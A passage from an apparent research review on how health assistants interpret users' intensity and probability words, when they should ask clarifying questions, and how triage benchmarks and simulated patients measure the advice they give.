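Many assistants now keep a memory of past conversations, so they could collect these observations. PIA already stores much of what is needed. It turns health conversations into 23 types of records, including symptoms, test results and sleep, and each record quotes the user. It also stores when something happened separately from when the user mentioned it, which would help match a word with a later measurement. But Yoon and colleagues tested whether PIA stores and finds the right records, not whether it interprets "bad" correctly for a particular user.

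Some memory systems discard observations of how a person uses intensity words. *MemBubble* (2026) prints a prompt that tells a model to remember things such as a user's tastes, background and long-term goals, but not the user's "momentary emotion or transient state". That is sensible for a list of preferences, but "the pain is severe today, about a 6" would count as a transient state, and the assistant would forget it.

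Tests of memory give developers little reason to build assistants that learn how each user uses intensity words. *RealCompanion* (2026) points out that personalisation has no observable ground truth, so researchers write questions to stand in for the moments when memory would matter. One popular test, LongMemEval, covers facts from earlier sessions. *PersonaVLM* (2026) describes another, PersonaMem, as covering facts and changing preferences. An assistant could do very well on both without knowing what a user means by "severe". Calibration to a user's words is easier to test than most personalisation, because the user can give a number along with the word, and the tester can hide the number and check whether the assistant predicts it.

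Schaaij, Boumans and colleagues (2025) come closer to a personal lexicon in *Towards Stable and Personalised Profiles for Lexical Alignment in Spoken Human-Agent Dialogue*. They build profiles of the words a person uses so that an assistant can talk more like them. These profiles don't record the magnitude the person means by each word.

The closest recent method is SubJudge, from *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026). It uses comparisons between pairs of items to place the items on a scale that allows for differences between people. It could estimate how harmful a particular person would find a request to an AI assistant. Other people can't judge a user's headache as they can a written request, because only she feels it, but an assistant could still borrow the idea by asking her whether today's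 pain is worse than last month's.

### When a calibration misleads

The most dangerous mistake is to discount a habitual exaggerator's words during a real emergency. Suppose a woman has called twenty headaches "terrible", rated most of them 4 out of 10, and recovered from all of them by the evening. Partial pooling will estimate that her "terrible" means about 4. That is a good estimate for her typical headache, but none of the twenty shows what she would write if she had a haemorrhage. She would probably write "terrible" again, because she has no stronger word left.

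The rule for reading a word shows how far to discount it. If she calls every headache "terrible", the word carries no information, and the chance that her headache is dangerous stays where it was before she used the word, which was 10% in the earlier example. The chance could drop below 10% only if she were less likely to say "terrible" about a dangerous headache than about a mild one, which would be very odd.

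People's usage also changes. A woman who has had a kidney stone since her last conversation may reserve "severe" for worse pain than before, so older observations should count for less. Illness could also change how someone writes. A person who is feverish, confused or exhausted may send three flat words where they would normally send a paragraph, and a calibration based on messages they wrote while healthy would be wrong just when they most need it. If a user's style suddenly changes, the assistant should trust the calibration less, and the change itself may be a reason to worry.

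A person may mean something different by "possible" when talking about cancer than when talking about a train delay. The evidence on how an outcome's severity affects meaning is too mixed to support a standard correction, so it is safer to keep separate estimates for health, money and everyday plans, with partial pooling so that data from each area also informs the others.

Several people may share an account. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in health assistants, lists questions asked on behalf of relatives as one source of clutter in a patient's record. If a mother means 60% by "likely" and her daughter means 90%, and both use the account equally, the assistant's estimate will settle at around 75%. More data will make the assistant more confident in that figure, which is 15 points wrong for each of them. The assistant should store an observation only when it knows whose word it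 is. If the mother writes "my son says the pain is severe", she may be repeating his word, so the assistant can't be sure how she uses "severe" herself.

The evidence on pain doesn't support starting from the average for a user's sex, age or nationality. Doing so would help if groups used words very differently and their members were much alike, but a wrong average would continue to distort readings for some time. If the assistant in the invented case had started from a mistaken group average of 60%, its first reading would have been 10 points too low. After one observation, its reading would still have been about 4 points lower than without the mistake.

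If an assistant guessed what people mean from the group they belong to, those who differ from their group would suffer most. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gave four models 1,000 questions about users' preferences without any record of past conversations. All four got fewer than 3% right, and GPT-4o-mini got 1.2% right when the preference went against a stereotype. The questions were about tastes, not pain, but an assistant that guesses how stoical a man is from his sex could make the same kind of mistake.

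A calibration is also private information. An entry showing that someone says "severe" for a 4 could hurt them if an insurer or employer saw it. The assistant could store only the word, the average and the number of observations, and delete the conversations, but then nobody could check whether an entry was wrong. PIA keeps the quotations but masks details that identify the user, and it lets people correct or delete records. This seems better, as long as users can see what the assistant has concluded about their words. Yoon and colleagues have tested PIA on real users over time but cannot publish the results for privacy reasons.

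### How far past usage may lower urgency

These failures usually do more harm when they make an assistant too calm than too alarmed, which is a reason to let a person's past usage raise the assistant's urgency freely but lower it only within limits. If a man who has never complained writes that his chest feels "quite bad", the assistant should take this more seriously than it would the same words from most people.

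In the example of the woman with twenty "terrible" headaches, her habit of using strong words may cancel the extra alarm that "terrible" would normally cause. At a minimum, though, it should not make the assistant less worried than if she had reported a headache without describing it. It also shouldn't affect how the assistant treats facts such as a stiff neck or a loss of consciousness. Her medical history differs from her word choice because twenty years of diagnosed migraine is evidence about the cause of a headache.

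A stricter limit would have the assistant treat a strong word in a possible emergency at least as seriously as it would from a stranger, but this would cause needless alarms. In the earlier example, a missed emergency does 100 units of harm and a needless hospital visit does 20, so it is better to go to hospital if the chance of danger is above one in six. "Terrible" meant a 22% chance of danger from a stranger and 14% from someone known to be dramatic. The stricter limit would therefore send the dramatic speaker to hospital for every "terrible" headache, and 86% of the visits would be needless. Each visit would do about 3 units more harm on average than staying at home. After repeated needless visits, the speaker may also start ignoring the assistant's advice or stop asking for it.

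That objection assumes that the assistant has the right person and the right calibration. If the speaker is actually the blunt one, "terrible" means a 53% chance of danger, and staying at home does about 43 units more harm than going. The stricter limit is therefore the better choice if, after reading "terrible", the assistant estimates more than about a 6% chance that it has mistaken a blunt speaker for a dramatic one. That chance could easily be higher than 6% if the assistant has only a few observations, the account is shared or the user may be confused. It may be lower if the assistant has many recent observations from someone it can identify, in which case the weaker limit would do less harm.

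A developer can build in such limits by storing them outside the personal memory. The health assistant in *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (2026) keeps medical knowledge and safety constraints that apply to everyone separate from its private record of each user. A developer could store a rule about sudden headaches with the shared constraints, so that learning that one user often says "terrible" could not weaken it.

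## Deciding whether to ask, and what to ask

An assistant that can't tell what a person means by "sudden" can ask, but a question takes time, and the person may answer wrongly or not at all. The assistant could also ask about many other things. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real health conversations with chatbots, reports that people generally leave details out of their first message, partly because they don't know which ones matter.

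A question is worth asking when some answer would change the advice, and would improve it by enough to repay the delay and effort. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea to papers that Lindley and Howard published in 1956 and 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned it into a procedure for language models, based on this formula:

value of a question = expected result of the best advice after the answer − expected result of the best advice now

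To calculate the first term, the assistant finds the best advice for each possible answer and averages the results, weighting each by how likely the answer is. It asks the most valuable question if that question's value outweighs the burden of asking it. Otherwise, it stops asking and gives its advice.

An answer can matter a great deal to the person and still have no value in this sense. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sweet maker whose price list is out of date. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the most profitable recipe stays the same, so a planner gains nothing by asking about it. Correcting the price of maltose changes which recipe is most profitable, so that question is worth asking.

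### A headache with invented numbers

Someone writes that a bad headache came on "suddenly", and the assistant thinks there is an even chance that the pain peaked fast. Fast-peaking headaches have a dangerous cause 10% of the time, and slow-peaking ones 0.2% of the time. A hospital visit counts as a loss of 1 unit and removes the danger. Staying at home with a dangerous cause counts as a loss of 200 units. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and are not clinical guidance for real headaches.

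| What the assistant does | Cost if the peak was fast | Cost if it was slow | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises staying at home | 20 | 0.4 | 10.2 |
| Advises going to hospital | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks, gets a perfect answer, then advises | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If the assistant doesn't ask, it should advise going to hospital, which counts as a loss of 1. A perfectly accurate answer would let people with slow-peaking headaches stay at home, reducing the expected loss to 0.7. The assistant should therefore ask if the delay and effort add a loss of less than 0.3, or about a third of a hospital visit.

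With these values, going to hospital is better whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 200, or 0.5%. If slow-peaking headaches were dangerous 2% of the time, the person's answer would move the chance of danger from 6% to either 10% or 2%. Both are well above 0.5%, so the assistant would advise hospital either way, and asking would not improve its advice.

The real figures may be closer to this second version. In the Canadian study of the Ottawa rule, just under 3% of the patients whose headaches built more slowly had a haemorrhage. Those patients had already gone to an emergency department, so the risk is probably lower among people who write to an assistant. The risk would have to be about six times lower for asking the question to have any value at these costs.

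Wrong answers can also make the question worthless. Suppose again that the danger is 0.2% for slow peaks, and that 500 of 1,000 people had a fast peak. If a fifth of those 500 answer "slow", they join the 500 who answer "slow" correctly. Of these 600 people, 11 are in danger (10 who had a fast peak and 1 who had a slow one), or about 1.8%. The assistant should send them to hospital too, so it gains nothing by asking. Asking helps only if fewer than about 3% of people with a fast peak answer "slow". That is a demanding standard, since when two doctors recorded the time to peak for the same Canadian patients, their records correlated poorly.

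Unanswered questions cause similar harm. If the assistant gives no advice until it hears back, and people who don't reply stay at home, asking does more harm than good when more than about 3% of people don't reply.

An assistant may have no good figure for the chance that "sudden" means a fast peak. Tang and colleagues don't need one, because they measure how badly the safest plan could turn out. For this headache, the safest plan is to go to hospital, and the worst that can happen is a needless visit, which is 0.6 worse than staying at home with a slow-peaking headache. The question therefore can't be worth more than 0.6, whatever people mean by "sudden".

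### When to act, ask or answer with conditions

If every plausible meaning of a word calls for urgent action, the assistant should advise that action in its first sentence. It can ask questions afterwards if the answers would help, for instance by giving an ambulance crew useful information.

If plausible meanings call for different actions, a question may be worthwhile, but the assistant should also say what to do in the meantime. With the "sudden" headache, it could write, "Please get ready to go to hospital. How long did the pain take to reach its worst?" People who don't reply then go to hospital, just as they would have if the assistant had asked nothing, though a wrong answer can still do harm.

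An assistant has more reason to ask a question before telling someone to stay at home than before sending them to hospital, because asking is much less risky. Suppose a person writes of a "terrible headache" without mentioning how it began, and only 2% of such headaches peak fast. With the same losses and dangers as before, staying at home has an expected loss of 0.79, which is lower than for a hospital visit. If everyone answers a question about the onset accurately, the expected loss falls to 0.41, because the few people with fast peaks now go to hospital. If a fifth of those people wrongly answer "slow", it is still only 0.49. Anyone who doesn't reply stays at home, as they would have without the question.

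In other cases, the assistant should answer at once and say what would change its answer. This also works when the word could mean different things but the person can't or won't reply. "If the pain reached its worst within a minute, go now" lets the person work out whether the advice applies. If they judge correctly, this works as well as asking a question and avoids the delay. The condition has to be a fact, because "Go now if it was sudden" repeats the person's vague word without clarifying it.

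Models already give conditional answers much of the time. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues rewrote 60 medical cases as patients' messages and collected 720 free-text answers from six models. Keyword searches suggested that 60% of the answers recommended more urgent care if something the model hadn't been told was true, 37% asked at least one direct question, and 9% asked the patient to measure something before deciding.

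One case described diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, without any test results. The models told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if checking was impossible. That last condition is easy to leave out, and it tells people what to do if they can't get the missing information.

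Conditional answers can also become hard to use. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) asked ChatGPT, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The reply first suggested sitting down and sipping water, then listed a dozen symptoms that would justify an emergency call, followed by common causes and four questions. Hua and colleagues think a dizzy reader would struggle to find the next step in this reply, and that ChatGPT should have asked a question and included a brief safety warning. The reply also told the user to call 911 if the dizziness was "new/severe", leaving the user to decide how bad "severe" is.

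### How often assistants ask

*CARE-Bench* measures how often models ask when they should. Hua and colleagues rebuilt medical conversations as a series of patient messages and gave 269 of these messages to 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken. In 74 of the messages, the patient left out information needed to choose a level of care. Only 19.0% of the replies to those 74 messages mainly asked for more information. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment without first asking for the missing information.

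Asking was even rarer in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), in which members of the public brought their own health questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues found a much higher rate, 37%, but they counted any direct question and didn't limit the count to cases where asking was the right step. For their 19.0%, Hua and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assign each reply a single main action, so a reply that gave advice and then asked something could count as advice. Some of the other four-fifths of replies may therefore have contained a question. One of the study's two human reviewers agreed with only 85% of GPT-5.5's labels.

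Models seem to ask more readily when asking is one of the actions they can choose. *PSEBench* (2026) gave models 1,362 patient-safety cases, each with a missing fact, and a command for requesting information. Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged roughly one request per case. Three models built for medicine almost never asked. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, made four or more requests in most cases but recovered few of the missing facts, so asking many questions is not a good sign in itself.

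Choosing the right question is harder. Tang and colleagues built 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, in which a person knows facts that the records lack. They used software to identify which of these facts would change the best plan, and paired those with facts that sound just as important but change nothing. In one task, it matters that the first vehicle must be back by 10:00, but not that the second must be back by 10:40. Four leading models were poor at working out what they needed to know. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the ones that didn't. The models planned reasonably well when they knew everything from the start, with 5% to 28% of their first plans unworkable, but when they had to uncover the facts themselves, 58% to 98% were unworkable.

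The same weakness appears in legal advice. *LexPilot* (2026), a test based on Chinese civil cases, has to tell models explicitly to ask a question, because otherwise they may predict a verdict without asking. The legal model LegalOne-8B was relatively good at detecting missing information but worse than most general models at asking about it.

### Whether asking improves the advice

Telling a model to ask more questions can make its advice worse. *MediQ* (2024) found that the leading models of the time became worse at diagnosis when told to ask questions. Diagnostic accuracy rose by 22.3% when the system used better estimates of the model's confidence to decide when to ask.

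In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) revealed the facts about 50 synthetic patients in four stages and let three models diagnose, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a doctor. When Qwen 3.8 27B asked for a fact, they tested it both with that fact and with a random one. It then made a diagnosis 68% of the time with the fact it had asked for and 57% of the time with the random one. Those diagnoses were right 65% and 67% of the time, respectively. Getting the fact it asked for may have made the model more likely to diagnose without making it more accurate, although with only 105 comparisons the difference in how often it diagnosed could be chance.

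Yang and Wu also compared this version of Qwen with one that could only diagnose or decline. The options to ask and to hand over prevented 14 of 32 wrong diagnoses, but also 43 of 105 correct ones. Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had every fact. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in only 2%, so the needless asking is partly a fault of Qwen in particular.

Training aimed at choosing questions has done better. *MedClarify* (2026) picks the question that should narrow the possible diagnoses the most, and reports accuracy gains of up to about 27 percentage points. *PCQC* (2026) trains a model using questions it could have asked but didn't. The model averaged 63.1% accuracy on four tests and needed a third fewer rounds of questions than a model trained only on whether its final diagnosis was right. *ResidencyRL* (2026) trained a model in simulated consultations. When the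 model had to take the history itself and name the condition, its accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.8%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

All three score the diagnosis, but someone deciding whether to go to hospital may not need one. A question that separates two diseases can greatly narrow the list of diagnoses, but it does not help with that decision if both diseases need the same urgent visit.

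Simulated patients also tend to be too helpful. Tang and colleagues compared 19 people with a language model playing the same role. After a planner got something wrong, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated user's. Methods that do well with simulated patients will probably help less with real ones.

The value-of-a-question rule has had mixed results too. Dong and colleagues tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The exceptions came when the penalty for each question was high. In a game that mixed guessing animals with diagnosing diseases, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 with the rule when each question lowered the score by 0.05, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. When the penalty was 0.20, it scored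 −0.96 with the rule, but would have scored 0 by asking nothing. With accurate probabilities, the rule can't do worse on average than asking nothing, so the model was probably overestimating how much the answers would help.

The models' confidence was also less reliable for diseases than for animals, which could be dangerous in the case of the "sudden" headache. If an assistant estimated the risk of a headache that peaked slowly at 0.2% when it was really 2%, it would ask a useless question and then use the answer to advise people to stay home.

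People generally like being asked. Sayres and colleagues had 130 people try both the ordinary Gemini and a version they had trained and prompted to ask about the person's situation. People found the second version more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference for which to use next time. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 802 adults to use either a plain chatbot or an agent that gathered context before helping them prepare for a medical appointment. Of those who answered a survey afterwards, 73.8% of the agent's users felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the chatbot's.

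Neither study shows that questions led people to better decisions about care. The agent also explained what to expect at the appointment and drew up a list of topics to raise, so the results can't be attributed to the questions alone. In Tan and colleagues' study, patients' ratings of a conversation did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of it.

### Wording the question

The assistant first has to decide which fact it needs. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes this as the missing fact about the patient that would separate the plausible answers. The assistant can then use several forms of question to find out that fact.

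| Form | Example | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to peak | "How long did the pain take to go from nothing to its worst?" | A possible emergency with a rapid onset | People misjudge short times |
| Effect on activity | "Can you walk to the bathroom and use your phone?" | Whether someone can manage alone | Stoical people carry on regardless |
| Comparison with the past | "How does this differ from your usual migraine?" | Spotting a change in one person | Says little about how two people compare |
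| Number | "Out of 100, how likely do you think it is?" | Probabilities | A 7 for pain means different things to different people |
| Choice of ranges | "Under a minute, 1 to 5 minutes, up to an hour, longer, or not sure?" | Advice that changes at known points | The options can steer the answer |

Numbers work much better for probabilities than for pain. In *Perspectives of Patients and Providers on Chronic Pain Assessment* (2025), Grau, Zempsky and colleagues spoke to 37 people with neurofibromatosis type 1, a genetic condition that often causes chronic pain, and to 16 clinicians. Many of the patients disliked rating their pain out of 10. One wanted to know what she was supposed to compare it with, and another called her pain "like a 15". Some clinicians thought patients inflated their scores to convey how much the pain affected their lives. If so, asking about their activities would be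 more direct.

The clinicians found numerical ratings useful for tracking one patient over time, but an assistant can use them this way only if it has a record of the person's earlier ratings. Without one, it has to ask the person to compare what they feel now with an episode they remember.

Asking what number someone means by a probability word can be worth a lot. In the earlier lease example, two people say they will "likely" get a job in another city, but one means 55% and the other 90%. If the assistant can't tell which of them is writing, its best advice is to sign the lease, which gains £75 on average. If it asks for a number, it can tell the first person to wait and the second to sign, which gains £650 on average. The question is therefore worth £575, far more than the few seconds it takes to answer. The reply also shows the assistant how this person uses "likely", which will help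 in later conversations.

A choice of ranges suits people who can't give an exact time. The ranges should divide where the advice changes, since finer distinctions only add effort. The options should also include "not sure", or people will guess. Even so, some people may assume the middle option is the normal one and lean towards it.

Fixed options are quick, but they miss things that nobody thought to include. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a symptom checker made by their company, Infermedica, over 116,890 completed sessions. Both used the same medical reasoning software. The version with fixed options took a median of 4 minutes 25 seconds and recorded 32 findings, while the chat version took 8 minutes 21 seconds and recorded 36. The chat also included an open question about recent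 life changes, and about 13% of its users reported a stressful situation, compared with 1% of those who saw only fixed options. Users chose their version, so some of these differences may come from differences between the two groups of users rather than from how the questions were asked.

Leading questions are most harmful when they invite a reassuring answer. The "sudden" headache example shows this, using invented shares of people who agree with whatever the question suggests. If the assistant asks, "It built up gradually, didn't it?" and a fifth of people with a fast peak agree, the question has no value. If it asks, "It came on all at once, didn't it?" and half of the people with a slow peak agree, they make a needless trip to hospital and the question's value falls from 0.3 to 0.15. Asking "How long did it take to reach its worst?" avoids both problems.

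### Unanswered questions and too many questions

Where a question appears can affect whether people answer it. In one of Sayres and colleagues' small studies, nearly everyone answered questions from an early version of their assistant. In the next study, the assistant wrote longer replies and sometimes put its questions in the middle, and only one person in ten answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. Eight of the ten people in the first study preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before answering, so people don't necessarily mind waiting for advice, but they do need to see that the assistant is waiting for a reply.

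If someone doesn't answer a question, the AI shouldn't assume the answer is "no", just as it shouldn't assume that a symptom they never mentioned is absent. They may have missed the question or feel too ill to type, so the advice should stay roughly as it was before the question.

Many people also leave before the questions end, so they get no advice from a tool that saves it all for the end. In Marecka and colleagues' study, 27% of people who started the fixed-option version and 46% of those who started the chat left before reaching a recommendation. Some were probably curious, and others may have found help elsewhere, but both figures are far above the 3% rate of non-response at which asking the headache question became harmful.

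The questions may not be why people leave. In Tan and colleagues' study, 42.5% of conversations with the agent that gathered context ended early, compared with 41.1% of those with the plain chatbot.

Each further question usually helps less because the assistant already has more information. When Dong and colleagues made a model ask a fixed number of questions, its score rose at first, then fell as the penalty for asking added up. Poorly chosen questions can also take the place of better ones. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal advice, deducts marks when a model focuses on whether the other side might retaliate and fails to ask about the contract, the payment or the delivery.

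Occasionally, though, two questions are worth asking together when neither is worth asking alone. Imagine that slow-peaking headaches are dangerous 2% of the time on average, but that the risk is 9.2% for the fifth of people who also have a stiff neck and 0.2% for everyone else. Fast-peaking headaches are dangerous 10% of the time, with or without a stiff neck. Asking only about the onset wouldn't change the advice, because even the 2% risk of a slow peak is too high for the person to stay at home. Nor would asking only about the neck, because someone without a stiff neck may have had a fast peak. But a person with a slow peak and no stiff neck can stay at home, so asking both questions cuts the expected loss from 1 to 0.76. Dong and colleagues' procedure evaluates only one question at a time, so it would select neither. An assistant should therefore also consider short sets of questions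 that fit in a single message.

*CLARA* (2026) warns that interrupting users often with clarifying questions could lead them to disregard the questions, which would make even the important ones less useful. This harm wouldn't show in a single conversation. The paper describes a system for questions about cancer genetics that asked for clarification every time it was critical, but also interrupted users 13 times without need. A rival system interrupted far less but missed one case where the answer depended on clarification.

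### The case for answering at once

With the "sudden" headache, asking a question can't make anyone safer, because everybody goes to hospital if the assistant doesn't ask. The only benefit of asking is that some people with harmless headaches avoid the trip, and the risk is that some people with dangerous ones may answer wrongly and stay at home. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out that too little urgency can delay or prevent life-saving treatment, while too much mainly leads to extra use of health services.

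The harm that needless visits do to other patients still has to count against recommending a visit. Hua and colleagues cite evidence that crowded emergency departments delay care and worsen outcomes. But this harm doesn't justify delaying urgent advice to someone who is probably in danger.

Some people don't need the assistant to know more about them. In one of Sayres and colleagues' studies, three of the 11 participants preferred the ordinary model, generally because their question didn't depend on personal details and the model's answer was thorough. If someone asks about a drug's common side effects, the assistant can list them without asking questions first.

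A conditional answer also stays useful after the conversation ends. A woman who tells an assistant at 9 pm that her neck isn't stiff may find that it is by 3 am. If the assistant has already told her to get emergency care should her neck become stiff, she will know what to do. A good reply to a worrying but unclear message can therefore be quite short, covering what to do now, the one fact that would change that advice, and what to do if things get worse.

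## Testing whether advice holds up across different ways of describing the same facts

An assistant can read "likely" as a sensible number and still give bad advice, so the most important test is of the advice itself. A change in wording should change the advice only if it conveys a relevant fact, rather than just the speaker's manner. Suppose two people both report headaches that reached their worst within ten seconds, but one calls the pain "horrendous" and the other calls it "not great". An assistant should send both to hospital. If a third person calls a headache "horrendous" but explains that it built up over an afternoon, different advice may be right.

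No study seems to have tested both halves of this with people's own descriptions of their symptoms, but several have tested parts of it.

### What happened when people consulted chatbots

Bean and colleagues tested whole conversations with language models. They gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten written medical scenarios each. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the health service's website. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

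When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right disposition 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right disposition less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing a disposition and worse at naming a condition.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people hadn't told them enough. Among the closely read conversations, 16 began with partial information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of them. People also left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. A test that scores only the chatbot's reply would miss those omissions, so tests should also record what the person decides to do.

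The trial can't show much about what people mean by "severe", because participants were retelling a written scenario, not describing their own headaches. The doctors who wrote the scenario chose its intensity words. Written scenarios avoid putting volunteers at risk, but they also remove the pain and fear that might change how someone writes.

### Why simulated patients are too alike

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so many developers test assistants with a language model that plays the patient. Bean and colleagues also did this, using GPT-4o in 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, well above the rate for real participants.

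The simulated patients also behaved much more uniformly than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly. The simulation was a poor guide even to which scenarios real people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only about 2 or 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated.

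Ten copies of GPT-4o are closer to one speaker than to ten, just as asking one model repeatedly what "likely" means is closer to asking one person than many. A tester could give each copy a different personality, but a model told to act stoical will use the words it associates with stoicism, which may not be the words stoical people use.

### Trials of newer assistants

The trial's three models are old, and its conversations date from August to October 2024. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a member of the research team replies that studies of patient triage with newer systems suggest the same problems remain. That may be right, but triage studies mostly use written cases, so they can't show whether people now get more from conversations with these systems.

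The largest recent study with real symptoms is more encouraging. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations in which 13,917 Fitbit users described their symptoms to one of five randomly assigned assistants, all using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One assistant let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis. Some users also reported a clinician's diagnosis. On average, the interviewing assistants were about 28% more accurate than the user-led one at including that diagnosis in a list of five.

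Two of the interviewing assistants had to cover standard topics, including when the symptoms began and how severe any pain was. They were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions. This difference could be due to chance. The study supports asking questions, but doesn't show that an assistant should always ask about onset and severity.

Breda and colleagues improve on the earlier trial by using people's own symptoms and words. But they scored the diagnosis rather than the decision about care, only 1,228 people reported a diagnosis to check against, and there was no comparison group without AI. A trial in China, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, has a design closer to that of Bean and colleagues. According to its registry entry, it compared the DeepSeek chatbot with a search engine, had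 6,360 participants and finished in July 2025. Its results don't seem to be public yet.

### Changing the tone of a message

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested the effect of tone directly. Their benchmark presents 1,954 clinical cases in original and rewritten forms, giving 6,232 scenarios in total. Some rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender. Others changed the tone of 295 cases, drawn from posts on a medical forum and messages to cancer doctors. GPT-4o wrote two versions of each of these cases, a colourful one with added words such as "really" and "very", and an uncertain one with added words such as "maybe" and "I think".

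Five models then answered three yes-or-no questions about each scenario: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, a referral or something similar. Ten physicians provided 7,356 annotations, each covering the same questions. A model's answer counted as correct if it matched the answer of most of the three physicians who read the original version.

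GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original cases, and the physicians scored 90.5%. With the colourful tone, GPT-4o's score fell by 10.11 points, and the score of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model, fell by 15.91.

These drops probably overstate the effect of tone. The original cases include many exam questions that never received a tone rewrite, so the comparison is partly between different cases. The physicians' accuracy also fell by about 7 points in this comparison, perhaps because the forum posts and cancer messages are harder, or because the colourful wording swayed the physicians too. GPT-4o lost only 3 to 5 points more than the physicians did, depending on which of the paper's figures is used.

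A second comparison is fairer because it uses only cases in which the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the rewrite and compares each rewrite with its original.

| Who answered | Change in accuracy after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 points |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 points |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 points |

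These figures average the tone and gender rewrites, so they don't isolate the effect of tone. The comparison also uses only cases where the physicians' majority held steady, so the physicians are almost certain to look steady. That could explain part of the smaller losses, but hardly a loss of 13 or 14 points. MedGemma changed least, but it was also the least accurate on the original cases, at 74.2%. A model can be perfectly steady and still useless, for example if it tells everyone to see a doctor.

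### When tone carries information

Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that a rewrite may differ clinically from the original even when the physicians' majority advice stays the same. They instructed GPT-4o to "emphasize symptoms slightly" when writing in the colourful tone. This caveat matters for intensity words because someone whose arms "really" hurt is probably in more pain than someone whose arms hurt, so some change in the advice may be correct.

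In the earlier headache example, "terrible" from a stranger was enough to make going to hospital the better choice, but the same word from someone known to be dramatic was not. An assistant would be correct to change its advice for the stranger, but a test that treats tone as irrelevant would count that change as an error.

How much an intensity word should change the advice therefore depends on who is speaking. When a language model rewrites a message, no real person chose the words, so nobody can say what magnitude an added "really" stands for. A tone test is cleanest when the message already states the facts that settle the decision, such as a stiff neck and a headache that peaked in ten seconds, because adding "horrendous" should then leave the advice unchanged.

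### Noise, answer formats and faulty rewrites

Models often give different advice when asked the same question again. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports a study in which GPT-5 got 42% of cases right on some attempts and wrong on others, though the researchers entered identical text each time. According to Bionity's *ChatGPT advises going to the doctor too often for harmless complaints*, the newer models in that study had fewer cases they always got wrong but more they answered inconsistently.

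A tester who collects only one reply per message would mistake much of the random variation between replies for an effect of wording. If a model recommends hospital 80% of the time whatever the tone, its replies to a plain message and a colourful version of it will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The tester should send each version perhaps 20 times and compare how often the model recommends hospital.

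Lowering a model's randomness makes its answers more consistent but not necessarily safer. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, found that a model still underestimated the urgency of some cases with warning signs after its answers had become more reproducible.

A model's score can also depend on how it has to answer. Hua and colleagues cite a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that this figure comes from variants of only four written cases, and that 28 of the 33 misses concerned asthma. They gave the basic versions of those cases to six newer models. The models missed 17% of the emergencies in the original exam format, which required them to choose a letter. When the cases were rewritten as patients' messages, the models missed 50% when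 answering freely and 21% when answering with a single letter.

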